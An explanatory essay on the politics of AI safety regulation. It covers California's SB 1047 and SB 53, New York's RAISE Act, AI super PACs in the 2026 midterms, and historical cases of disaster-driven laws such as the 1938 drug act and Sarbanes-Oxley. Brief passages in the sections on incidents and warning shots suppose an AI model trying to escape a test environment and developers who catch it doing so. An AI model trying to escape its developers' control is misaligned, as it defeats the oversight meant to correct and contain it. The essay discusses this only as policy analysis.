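Some supporters of SB 1047 thought its opponents had exaggerated its demands. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argued in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the bill's safeguards mostly required companies to have a policy, tell the state what it was and follow it. On his reading, the two California bills are more alike than the table suggests.

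Lobbying is one explanation for the weaker bill. Another possible explanation is what political scientists call "structural power", the influence companies have because a government depends on private investment. A company can benefit from this influence without lobbying. Newsom began his veto message by noting that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

The other explanation is that Newsom got the evidence he had asked for. On the day of the veto, he announced that experts would help the state develop its rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Their final report emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have encouraged Wiener to include those ideas in SB 53. Culpepper's theory includes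 deference to experts, and Li, who had criticised SB 1047, was one of the group's leaders. But Culpepper focused mainly on committees that companies appoint or staff, and academics led this one.

Term limits prevented Newsom from running for governor again in 2026, so we can't tell whether Californians would have voted against him because of the veto.

In New York, the companies had another chance to seek changes after the legislature passed the RAISE Act. The state's governor can negotiate substantial changes to a bill when signing it, and Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition of amendments that brought it closer to SB 53. The amendments reduced the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Few voters follow that stage of lawmaking, so it is a better example of quiet politics than the public argument over SB 1047.

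### Super PACs in the 2026 midterms

AI companies' executives and investors also used super PACs to try to influence who would write the laws. These political committees can raise and spend unlimited sums in American elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future, which wants light federal regulation, launched in August 2025 with money from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. A rival network, Public First, followed within months and supports stricter rules. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave Public First $1 million. His company, Anthropic, gave millions more to an associated non-profit on condition that none of the money went to elections.

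Public First spent more than $63 million, and 10 of the 17 congressional candidates it backed won. Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won, with two races still uncalled when NDTV Profit reported the results. Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats, so its higher win rate doesn't show that it was more effective.

*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how misleading a super PAC's win rate can be. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as the model for the AI groups, claimed to have backed winners in about 92% of its races. By White's count, it won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its money went to candidates who lost.

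The AI networks mostly avoided competitive races in the general election. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to such races, and campaign finance experts told him that the groups had realised how unpopular AI was. In the largest exception, Leading the Future and a closely linked group spent a reported $4.1 million to $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, a Republican senator from South Carolina. She lost in a state that Donald Trump had won by 18 points in 2024 (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Republicans did badly across the country, so her defeat is weak evidence of how AI money affects elections.

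Leading the Future had its best-known success in June, in a Democratic primary in Manhattan. It spent $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and he lost. But Public First spent $15 million supporting him, so spending alone can't explain the result. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) quotes a later interview in which Bores claimed that the campaign against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI". If he is right, the industry drew attention to a subject that it had reason to keep quiet.

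This spending doesn't fit Culpepper's theory well. Companies that can rely on lobbyists and deferential legislators have little need to fight elections, so the super PACs may mean that the AI industry no longer expected quiet politics to protect it. They may also have been meant to deter legislation. Sacha Haworth, who runs the Tech Oversight Project, argued that Leading the Future wanted to intimidate lawmakers into avoiding AI safety altogether, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*. We can't judge from election results whether that worked, because successful intimidation would keep bills from being introduced.

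The money did not reliably buy politicians' agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds, the Republican who won the race for governor of Florida, but he then supported state AI regulation that its funders opposed. Wiener won a seat in Congress with help from Public First, as did Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature.

After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to President Biden, predicted in a syndicated article carried by NDTV Profit that members of Congress would fear voters more than pro-AI spending. If he is right, quiet politics on AI would end, at least for a time. The industry still has an advantage, because blocking a federal law is much easier than passing one. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

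### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

Companies can also weaken their own safety rules when nobody outside can stop them. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards for a model. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and dropped that promise. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

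Wiener had warned after the veto of SB 1047 that "voluntary commitments from industry are not enforceable". SB 53 had taken effect by the time Anthropic changed its policy, but it couldn't have prevented the change, because it requires large developers to publish a safety framework, not to promise a pause. Voters weren't a threat to Anthropic either, since hardly any named technology as the country's most important problem at the time.

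More public attention probably would not have saved the pledge. A company that pauses alone loses ground to rivals that continue, however much voters care. Public attention could have helped by leading to a law that bound all the companies at once. Companies have paused some work without such a law, as OpenAI and Anthropic did after the incidents of summer 2026.

### Pressure without mass attention

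In several cases from 2025 and 2026, by contrast, an industry or a company made concessions even though few voters were likely to base their vote on the issue.

On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a large budget bill. The House had approved a version that would have stopped states from enforcing such laws for ten years. Large technology companies and investors supported the moratorium, while state attorneys general and governors, including many Republicans, opposed it. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, abandoned a compromise she had negotiated and moved to strike the provision. Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI imitations of their voices.

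The margin exaggerates how strongly senators opposed the moratorium, since some of its supporters joined the majority once they had clearly lost. Mass opinion had little to do with the defeat. State officials knew without hearing from voters that Congress was about to take away their powers. They had staff, lawyers and direct access to senators, much like the Danish unions in Culpepper's account. Their task was also easier because they were trying to block a measure.

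Lawsuits can put pressure on a company without involving legislators. In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. A week later OpenAI announced parental controls for ChatGPT, which it introduced at the end of September. The company said the work was already under way, so the lawsuit may only have sped it up. *Raine v. OpenAI* also attracted national news coverage, which makes it an imperfect example of pressure without attention, but a company has to answer a lawsuit whether or not the public is interested. However, a suit of this kind needs a victim, so it can't easily force a company to prevent a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

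Employees have leverage too, because AI companies compete for a small number of skilled people. Brockman had given Leading the Future $25 million and planned to give another $25 million. He withdrew the second donation in September 2026 after OpenAI's staff, angry about the campaign against Bores, objected strongly. The staff influenced one executive's donation, a much smaller change than altering how the company builds its models.

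SB 53 is the most important of these cases because it became law. Its sponsors were three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to a California Legislature analysis. They had a committed legislator in Wiener, a report by experts the governor had chosen, and eventually the support of one large AI company.

Low public attention leaves disputes over AI to organised groups. Companies are usually the best organised, but state officials, advocates and a company's own staff can still win without public attention when they have leverage of their own. Their gains so far have been modest. They blocked a moratorium, may have hastened a product change, stopped a donation and obtained a disclosure law. They have not yet got any American state to require outside tests of a frontier model before its release.

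### Should advocates try to raise public attention?

If quiet politics favours companies, people who want stricter AI laws have a reason to draw public attention to the issue. Culpepper and Lee make the general case in *Billionaire Backlash*. They argue that corporate lobbying usually outweighs public opinion, but that a scandal can turn "latent opinion", views people hold but don't act on, into outrage that legislators find hard to ignore. According to a review in Prospect, they believe this gives reformers a chance to pass laws that would otherwise fail. *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?* (Grossmann, 2026) describes their view that such a backlash can be useful in a political system that has become hard to change.

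This strategy suits AI in one respect, because most people already think AI is risky. Advocates still have to persuade them to care more about it and convince politicians that voters care. Some groups are already trying. Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger AI safeguards, intends to oppose candidates whom the AI industry supports, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

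One objection is that public attention could polarise AI regulation. If it becomes a Democratic cause, Republicans may oppose it for that reason alone, and a bill that needs 60 votes in the Senate would fail. *Banklash* provides some evidence against this. Its scandal article had about the same effect whether it included comments from a left-wing party (0.10 points) or a right-wing party (0.13 points). Culpepper told The Journalist's Resource that many of his colleagues would have expected a much more partisan response.

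However, the experiment's design limits what we can learn from it about polarisation. Except in Switzerland, the left-wing and right-wing articles ended with almost the same policy position. The researchers therefore tested how people respond when they hear one party or another criticise a bank, not when the parties disagree about what to do. The lack of an effect in the United States during the 2020 election campaign is also a reason for caution, if the researchers' explanation is correct.

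American politics in late 2026 gave some support to both sides. Voters in both parties opposed data centres, but politicians were less united. After the midterms, Greg Casar, chair of the House progressive caucus, called on the new Democratic majority to protect Americans from "AI billionaires". That language may appeal to his supporters, but it makes it harder for Republicans to vote for the same bill. Public First tried to avoid this problem by supporting candidates from both parties, but the Democrats it supported did better, and several of the Republicans lost.

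The other objection is that people will be angry at the wrong target. Anger seems to be a large part of how scandals work. According to a project report published by CORDIS, the European Union's research information service, people who read the scandal articles in *Banklash* wanted stricter regulation partly because the articles made them angry. They rated six statements, which were about jail for reckless executives, bonuses, the availability of credit, tax loopholes, officials who go to work for banks, and powers to punish banks that exploit customers. None was about how much capital a bank must hold to survive its losses, which matters more for preventing a financial crisis than most of these. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether angry people want the rules that would do the most good.

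People also tend to direct their anger at companies they already resent. After the financial crisis, Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary imposed punishing taxes on foreign banks, while German carmakers in the country kept their favourable arrangements. Culpepper adds that attention can correct the balance between business and the public only if people get the same news, and that the rise of populism has made this less likely.

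Public resentment of AI has mostly focused on data centres, and a legislator can respond by supporting a local moratorium on construction without changing the rules on testing frontier models. Advocates who want those rules changed have to direct public attention to a particular bill, which has to exist before the attention arrives.

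## When does a disaster lead to new law?

After a disaster many people want the government to act, but legislators still need a bill and enough votes to pass it. In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon used this gap between attention and action to explain the timing of American policy changes. He described three mostly independent "streams". In the problem stream, the public and officials come to see something as a problem, often because of a crisis. In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff and interest groups develop proposals. The politics stream consists of elections, lobbying and changes in the national mood. A major law becomes possible in a "policy window", a short period in which a problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

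Experts often develop proposals before an issue gets public attention, because they can need years to make an idea workable, affordable and acceptable to politicians, while attention can move on in weeks. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016), in *Multiple streams analysis*, explain that advocates prepare solutions in advance and wait for a problem to attach them to. Most windows of opportunity close before anyone can use them. Policymakers may stay interested in a problem only if they know that a solution exists, so a finished bill can help to keep a window open.

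This supports keeping a draft AI law ready, which is a weaker recommendation than passing one before an incident.

Kingdon's theory is better at explaining how an issue gets onto the agenda than whether a law will follow. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes later work that separates an "agenda window", in which a proposal is matched to a problem, from a "decision window", in which supporters have to win enough votes. Veto powers and the size of each party matter mainly in the decision window. The theory can also fit almost any outcome, since one can always explain a failed bill by saying that the streams did not meet.

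### Why attention fades

The economist Anthony Downs gave the best-known explanation of why windows close. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, argued that public attention to most domestic problems goes through five stages:

1. Before the public notices the problem, experts or interest groups may already be alarmed. Conditions are usually worse at this stage than later.
2. A dramatic series of events alarms the public, and people are confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
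3. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and would require sacrifices, often because millions benefit from whatever causes the problem.
4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject, others are bored, and a newer issue is usually competing for their attention.
5. The problem gets little attention apart from occasional revivals, but the agencies and programmes that the government set up earlier usually survive.

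Downs wrote that problems that go through this cycle generally share three traits to some degree. Only a minority suffers from them, usually less than 15% of the population. The arrangements that cause them benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And they aren't exciting in themselves, or no longer are. The risk of an AI catastrophe has the first two traits, since AI has seriously harmed few people so far and many others profit from it or use it. It may lack the third, because companies keep releasing new models that make news. Public interest in AI could therefore last longer than Downs's cycle suggests.

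Downs relied on his impressions of the environmental movement. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested his idea against 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. In almost every policy area, this activity had a clear peak decade, which came during or just after the peak of public concern. Activity then fell, but in the areas that allowed a comparison, it was still on average 66% higher than before the peak decade. The government was growing for most of this period, which may explain part of the difference. In transport, the change was small.

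Laws that a legislature passes while the public is paying attention tend to outlast the public's interest. If a law contains mistakes, few voters may still be following the subject when legislators need to correct it.

### Which disasters become focusing events

Kingdon called an event that draws attention to a problem a "focusing event". He applied the term to disasters, powerful symbols and policymakers' personal experiences. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, considers that too broad. His book *After Disaster* (1997) limits the term to sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or reveal that greater harm is possible. The harm must also fall on a particular place or group, and the public and policymakers must learn of the event at almost the same time.

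The timing matters because a company that hears of a problem first can prepare an explanation before anyone asks for one. When everyone hears of it at the same time, the company's critics have a better chance of influencing how people understand the event.

Birkland compared congressional testimony after earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes led to discussion of how to reduce future damage, because seismologists and engineers were organised and had a federal programme to promote. No comparable group of experts was organised around hurricanes, and hearings after them dealt more with relief for victims.

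Birkland also found that the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 had a different effect from the Exxon Valdez oil spill ten years later. Television viewers could see the oil and the dead birds. At Three Mile Island, little radiation escaped, and people disagreed about whether it had harmed anyone. Supporters and opponents of nuclear power were already organised, and each side could cite the accident as evidence. According to Signé's summary of Birkland's findings, an event's influence depends on existing public interest, how clear its causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use it.

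### The drug law of 1938

In early 1933 Walter Campbell, the head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), went to see Rexford Tugwell, a new assistant secretary of agriculture, about pesticide residues on fruit. Campbell also explained what else was wrong with the 1906 food and drug law, according to the Food and Drug Law Institute's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary of the Passage of the 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* (2018). A bill to replace the law reached the Senate the same year.

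Manufacturers and advertisers fought the bill, and Senator Royal Copeland spent years turning it into something Congress might pass. Women's organisations campaigned for it. The FDA exhibited harmful products that were legal to sell, and a reporter named the display "The American Chamber of Horrors". *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) recounts that by 1937 the two sides had settled most of their arguments, but Congress still had not acted.

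That autumn a Tennessee company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a new drug against bacterial infections. It had dissolved the drug in a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company had not done any. The FDA puts the number of deaths at 107, many of them children. A medical history, *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995), counts 105. Inspectors recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons the company had made. Those 6 gallons caused all the deaths, so it was easy to see how much worse the disaster could have been.

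President Franklin Roosevelt signed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act on 25 June 1938, about eight months after the deaths from Elixir Sulfanilamide became public. Its controls on cosmetics and medical devices came from the long effort to replace the 1906 Pure Food and Drug Act. The deaths led Congress to add a requirement that companies show a new drug to be safe before selling it.

The safety requirement, one of the act's most important provisions, was a response to the disaster, which counts against the view that a law should be complete beforehand. But preparation still helped, because Congress could add the requirement to a bill it had already argued over for years, and an existing agency was ready to enforce it. Ballentine claims only that the deaths "hastened" the act, so it might have passed eventually without them.

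### The Oil Pollution Act of 1990

Congress had considered bills on liability for oil spills since the mid-1970s. One obstacle was disagreement over whether a federal law should override stricter state laws. Senator George Mitchell of Maine and others wanted states to remain free to impose unlimited liability. They also opposed joining an international agreement that would have limited what shipowners had to pay.

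On 24 March 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska's Prince William Sound and spilled about 11 million gallons of crude oil. It was clear which ship and company were responsible. That June, three more tankers and barges spilled oil within about a day of each other, in Rhode Island, Texas and the Delaware River, which made it harder to treat the Alaska spill as a freak accident. Both houses of Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act without a dissenting vote, and President George H. W. Bush signed it on 18 August 1990.

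Much of the act built on laws and proposals that predated the spill. In 1986 Congress had created a trust fund to pay for oil spills but hadn't authorised anyone to spend the money. The act authorised spending of up to $1 billion per incident. President Jimmy Carter had proposed double bottoms for new tankers in 1977, and the act required full double hulls, with a gradual phase-out of older ships. It also raised the limit on liability for large tankers from $150 to $1,200 per gross ton and left states free to impose more liability.

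The Exxon Valdez spill contributed few new ideas, but it gave legislators a strong reason to stop blocking a bill. Exxon's cleanup, which cost about $2 billion, showed how inadequate the old liability limits were. The spill also helped settle the dispute over state powers in the states' favour. The draft federal AI bill of June 2026 raised the same dispute, so AI companies that want pre-emption may have their own reason to get a federal law before an incident.

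### The Senate vote on background checks in 2013

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (Carpenter and Sin, 2007) observes that scholars of regulation commonly say new regulatory laws follow tragedies or scandals. Looking only at such laws overstates the influence of disasters because it leaves out the disasters after which no law passed.

On 14 December 2012 a gunman killed 20 children and six adults at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. Senators Joe Manchin, a Democrat, and Pat Toomey, a Republican, proposed extending background checks to sales at gun shows and online. President Barack Obama supported the proposal, and in national polls about nine in ten Americans favoured background checks for all gun buyers. On 17 April 2013 the Senate voted 54 to 46 for the proposal, six votes short of the 60 it needed.

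The proposal was ready and simple, since it extended an existing system. But the National Rifle Association (NRA) opposed it, and many gun owners, unlike most supporters of background checks, were willing to vote on this issue alone. In Gallup's poll that April, only about 4% of Americans named guns as the country's most important problem. Four Democrats from rural states voted against the proposal, and only four Republicans voted for it.

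Opponents could also point out that the new checks would not have stopped the gunman, because he had used weapons that his mother had bought legally.

Several states, including New York, Connecticut and Colorado, passed stricter gun laws within months of the December 2012 shooting at Sandy Hook Elementary School. Congress did not pass a significant gun law until June 2022, after another school shooting, in Uvalde, Texas. The whole country had heard the same news in 2012, so the different results probably had more to do with the strength of the opposition and the number of votes needed than with public attention. In September 2013, Colorado voters removed two state senators from office over the new laws, a kind of backlash that members of Congress had feared.

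### What the successful laws had in common

The table compares the three cases on four conditions: a ready proposal, organised advocates, a clear cause and weak opposition.

| | Drug law of 1938 | Oil Pollution Act of 1990 | Background checks, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready proposal | Bill dating from 1933, with a new safety rule | Liability bills dating from the 1970s | Extension of an existing system |
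| Organised advocates | The FDA and women's organisations | Environmental groups and coastal states | Gun-control groups |
| Clear cause | An untested product | A single ship | A gunman, but with guns the proposal did not cover |
| Opposition | Most disputes settled by 1937 | Much weaker after the spill | Strong and backed by committed voters |
| Time from event to outcome | About 8 months | About 17 months | 4 months |

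The failed gun proposal differed most clearly from the successful laws in the opposition it faced. Every case had a proposal and organised advocates. The oil law took four times as long as the gun proposal and still passed, so speed did not decide the outcome. A law can pass well over a year after a disaster if nobody powerful is trying to block it.

Three cases can illustrate these conditions but not prove them. The conditions also overlap, because opposition is harder to sustain when the cause is clear. For example, Exxon's allies could not plausibly deny that a tanker had spilled the oil.

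### Would an AI incident meet the conditions?

Of these conditions, AI comes closest to meeting the need for a ready proposal. Legislators could copy SB 53 or the RAISE Act, revive parts of SB 1047, or use the FRONTIER Act. But the AI safety laws that states have passed are mostly about disclosure. If an incident made Congress want to require outside tests of frontier models, it would have less experience to draw on than it would for disclosure rules.

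Both sides of the debate over AI regulation are well organised and have super PACs, which makes AI look more like nuclear power or guns than like oil spills. However, AI companies have no equivalent of the gun owners who vote on a single issue. Voters are more likely to punish a politician for being close to the AI industry than for regulating it, so the opposition to regulation may be weaker than its spending suggests.

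The hardest condition to meet is a clear cause. Some harm from AI is diffuse. If companies replace workers with AI over several years, the harm has no single date, and each employer can give other reasons for its layoffs. Other incidents are too technical for most people to judge. If a model tries to escape from a test environment, the only evidence may be records of its actions, which experts have to interpret, and many of those experts work for AI companies.

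People can also dispute whether AI caused a harm. If someone uses a chatbot to help plan an attack, legislators can blame the attacker, the supplier of the materials or the company that made the model. In the lawsuit over Adam Raine's suicide, OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused his death.

Companies often learn of an incident before anyone else. They can investigate, fix the immediate fault and publish their own account weeks later, when the event no longer meets Birkland's criterion that everyone learn of it at the same time. SB 53 does little to change this, because the incident reports that developers send to the state are exempt from California's public-records law, and the state publishes only anonymised summaries. A company can therefore comply fully with the reporting rule without the public hearing about the incident at the time, although an incident that harms people outside the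 company is harder to keep quiet.

The kind of harm may also matter. Signé describes a 2024 study by Schiff of how public attention to AI on social media affected Congress's agenda. It found that policymakers followed the public when people discussed the economic side of AI, but not when they discussed its ethics. An incident that destroys jobs or savings might therefore influence Congress more than one that mainly worries researchers, although the study covered ordinary discussion, not the aftermath of a disaster.

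A sudden attack by AI agents that shut down a city's hospitals for several days would probably satisfy every part of Birkland's definition. But an AI safety law is supposed to prevent incidents on this scale. A milder incident would be more useful as a warning but easier to ignore.

### The debate over warning shots

AI safety writers use the term "warning shot" for a serious but limited AI failure that alerts people to a larger danger. In a 2020 online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later worked at OpenAI, defined the term more narrowly, requiring that the failure make many governments, AI researchers and other relevant people much more worried about existential risk. A warning shot by that definition always changes minds, and it is not yet clear whether any real incident would qualify.

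Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) that a fire alarm helps people to leave a building partly because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, which makes leaving socially acceptable. He expected no comparable signal before the arrival of AI as capable as humans, because after each advance people could still say that the dangerous kind was far away.

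His colleague Nate Soares made the political case in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change the Picture Much* (2022). He argued that even after COVID-19 had shown what a pandemic could do, governments had not stopped "gain-of-function" research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous in order to study them. If millions of deaths did not lead governments to restrict a small field with few commercial interests behind it, he saw little reason to expect a better response to a warning about AI.

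Disagreement about the origin of COVID-19 weakens this comparison with the Exxon Valdez spill. Scientists and governments still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory, so opponents of restrictions could deny that research had anything to do with it. The US government did restrict funding for such research in May 2025, but it acted by executive order rather than a new law, five years after the pandemic began. The example suggests that governments respond slowly when people dispute the cause of an event, though it doesn't show that they ignore all warnings. People would also dispute the causes of many AI incidents.

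In a 2024 essay, Buck Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued that catching their own model trying to escape might not persuade developers to stop using it. Sceptical colleagues could call the behaviour a fluke or a product of strange instructions, and withdrawing the model would be expensive while competitors were close behind. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic after the incidents of summer 2026 suggest that companies will accept some cost, at least for a while.

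Others expect a much stronger response. Matthew Barnett, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued in *My Thoughts on the Social Response to AI Risk* (2023) that many accounts of AI catastrophe wrongly assume society will do little until it is too late. He expected governments to take AI more seriously as its effects became more visible, and cited President Biden's executive order on AI as an early sign. If he is right, regulation is likely to come anyway, and advocates should worry more about its quality. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Barnett's argument depends more on what governments do once AI is far more powerful.

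Katja Grace, founder of the research group AI Impacts, argued in *Beyond Fire Alarms* (2021) that people often respond to dangers through discussion, research and accumulating evidence, without needing a single dramatic event. SB 53 gives her argument some support, since California passed it after an expert report and without an AI disaster.

The drug law of 1938 partly supports both sides of this debate. The poisoning prompted a strong response, including a safety rule that Congress added at the last moment, but campaigners had spent four years preparing the bill before anyone died.

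## Are laws passed soon after a disaster worse?

Crisis legislation is law passed soon after a disaster or scandal and because of it. Researchers have studied one example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, in unusual detail. The US Congress passed it in 2002 after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecommunications company WorldCom. Its critics treat it as a warning against legislating in a crisis. But the drug law of 1938 and the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 also followed disasters, and both have lasted for decades. Disasters don't always lead to bad laws, so the question is whether they make bad laws more likely.

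### How a disaster could lead to a worse law

Critics of crisis legislation give four main reasons to expect bad results. Legislators have little time to hold hearings or read the research. Voters demand visible action, which favours bans and prison sentences over less visible measures that might work better. Advocates attach their existing proposals to the new problem, as in Kingdon's account of policy windows. And legislators who notice flaws in a bill tend to keep quiet, because an opponent can accuse anyone who votes no of siding with the culprits.

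The third reason weakens the case for keeping a draft AI law ready. A draft written before the disaster saves time, but it may address a different problem.

Three tests can help to judge whether a crisis law was bad:

- Did it address what caused the disaster?
- Did legislators, regulators or courts have to repair it later?
- Did its benefits exceed its costs?

None of these tests is decisive. A law can do good without addressing the cause of the disaster that prompted it. A later amendment may mean that the law was faulty, or only that an industry lobbied successfully. Costs are also easier to measure than benefits, because nobody can count the disasters that a law prevented.

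### How Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, after admitting that it had overstated its profits. Congress began hearings that month. The House of Representatives passed a bill on 24 April 2002 by 334 votes to 90, but the Senate moved more slowly. Romano (2005), in *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, describes how Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee proposed more than a hundred amendments to a stricter Democratic bill. The committee eventually approved the bill by 17 votes to 4. Even then, the best the Senate's majority leader hoped for was a vote after the August recess, and opponents thought interest in Enron had passed.

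News of the WorldCom fraud broke on 26 June. The Senate took up the bill on 8 July and passed it a week later by 97 votes to 0. WorldCom filed for bankruptcy on 21 July, and House and Senate negotiators soon agreed on a text almost identical to the Senate's. On 25 July the House approved it by 423 to 3 and the Senate by 99 to 0. President George W. Bush signed it on 30 July, about eight months after Enron's bankruptcy but less than five weeks after the WorldCom news.

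The two main congressional committees involved held 17 hearings between December and the spring. However, none of the Senate committee's ten hearings dealt with a specific bill, and none of its 39 witnesses came from a business group, although the eventual bill would regulate business. Several of the act's rules first appeared in the Senate bill, which the committee's chairman, Paul Sarbanes, drafted after the hearings ended.

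Senators then said little about some of these rules. Of the 53 senators Romano counted speaking about the bill in July, 23 mentioned tougher criminal penalties, but only eight mentioned a rule on the independence of audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee a company's accounts. The Senate added a ban on company loans to executives without debate or a recorded vote. Its banking committee had earlier chosen to require only disclosure of such loans, because some witnesses said there could be good reasons for them.

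Congress was under intense pressure to act. By 23 July the main American share index had lost more than a third of its value in a year. In the first seven months of 2002, 77% of the business stories on the main evening news programmes were about corporate scandals, up from 11% a year earlier. Republicans preferred the House bill, but midterm elections were approaching and they did not want to look soft on corporate crime. Phil Gramm, the senior Republican on the committee, complained that "it's hard to argue logic in a feeding frenzy", but he voted for the bill.

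One clear case of an old proposal attached to a new problem is a ban sought by Arthur Levitt, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, until early 2001. He had tried to stop accounting firms from selling consulting services to the companies they audited. Members of both parties opposed him, and in November 2000 he settled for a partial ban. After Enron collapsed, Senate Democrats relied on his advice, and a stricter version of the ban became law. Romano gives a starker example, a campaign finance law passed the same year that had been stuck in Congress before the scandal. Enron had made large political donations, but nobody claimed that they had caused its bankruptcy.

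### Romano's review of four rules

Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, called the act's rules on how companies govern themselves "quack corporate governance". She compared four of them with the research on whether such rules work.

| Rule | Studies | Against the rule | For the rule | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All members of the audit committee must be independent of the company | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
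| Auditors may not sell most consulting services to companies they audit | 25 | 19 | 5 | 1 |
| Companies may not lend to their executives | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chief executives and finance chiefs must certify the accounts | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In this table, a study counts as "against" a rule if it found that the rule had no benefit or did harm. Ten of the audit committee studies found that a fully independent committee improved neither a company's performance nor the honesty of its accounts. According to Romano, three of the five favourable studies had seriously flawed methods. A few studies suggested that having a financial expert on the committee was more useful than full independence, but the act only requires companies to disclose whether they have one.

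The consulting ban is based on the idea that an auditor who earns large consulting fees from a company will be reluctant to challenge its accounts. Fifteen of the 25 studies found no link between consulting and audit quality, and one found no link at the largest accounting firms. Three found that audits got better, perhaps because an auditor who has installed a company's inventory system understands its accounts better. The best-known study that found consulting made audits worse lost that result when other researchers refined its statistical model.

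The evidence on the other two rules is thin. The single study of executive loans found that managers who borrowed to buy 100 shares in their company ended up with an average of eight more shares than before. Romano inferred that the loans were serving their purpose of giving managers a stake in the company, and called the ban "self-evidently a public policy error". That is a strong conclusion from one study with a small effect, particularly as the study did not examine whether there were cheaper ways to get managers to own shares. The two studies of certification contradicted each other. One found that investors learned nothing from it, and the other found that early certification by banks gave investors good news.

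Romano's review makes a fair case that Congress paid little attention to research, but a weaker one that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was bad. She acknowledges that much of the research appeared after Congress voted, though she says enough was available on audit committees and consulting to justify caution. Many of the studies also measured small adjustments to company accounts, which are far more common than fraud on the scale of Enron's. A rule could prevent a few enormous frauds without making much difference to the average company.

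The rules were also more relevant to the scandals than she suggests. Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more for consulting than for auditing in 2000, and WorldCom had lent its chief executive hundreds of millions of dollars. These facts gave legislators reason to suspect a connection, though they don't prove that consulting or loans caused the frauds.

Her review also left out the most important parts of the act, including section 404 and the creation of a new regulator for auditors, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Section 404 requires companies to assess their internal controls (their procedures for preventing errors and fraud) and pay an auditor to check the assessment. Bainbridge (2011), in *Dodd-Frank*, largely agrees with Romano but notes that section 404 proved more controversial than any of the four rules she criticised.

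### Brown's and Coffee's replies

Brown (2006), in *Criticizing the Critics*, conceded that Congress had rushed the act with an election in mind and had drafted it unevenly. He still thought the act had improved how companies were run, and three of the improvements he listed were rules Romano had attacked. He thought the critics were hostile mainly because the act contradicted their theory that a corporation is a set of private contracts and works best when states compete to offer companies the best law. He added that there was not yet enough evidence to say whether some of the rules cost more than they were worth.

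John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia, made a more fundamental objection in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012). He agreed with the critics that financial reforms tend to pass only after a crash, but he attributed this to the strength of industry lobbying. Banks and accounting firms get their way in ordinary times because they are few and well organised and have a great deal at stake, while investors are numerous and scattered, and each has too little at stake to spend time on lobbying. A crisis briefly makes investors angry enough that a politician can use their support to defeat the lobbies.

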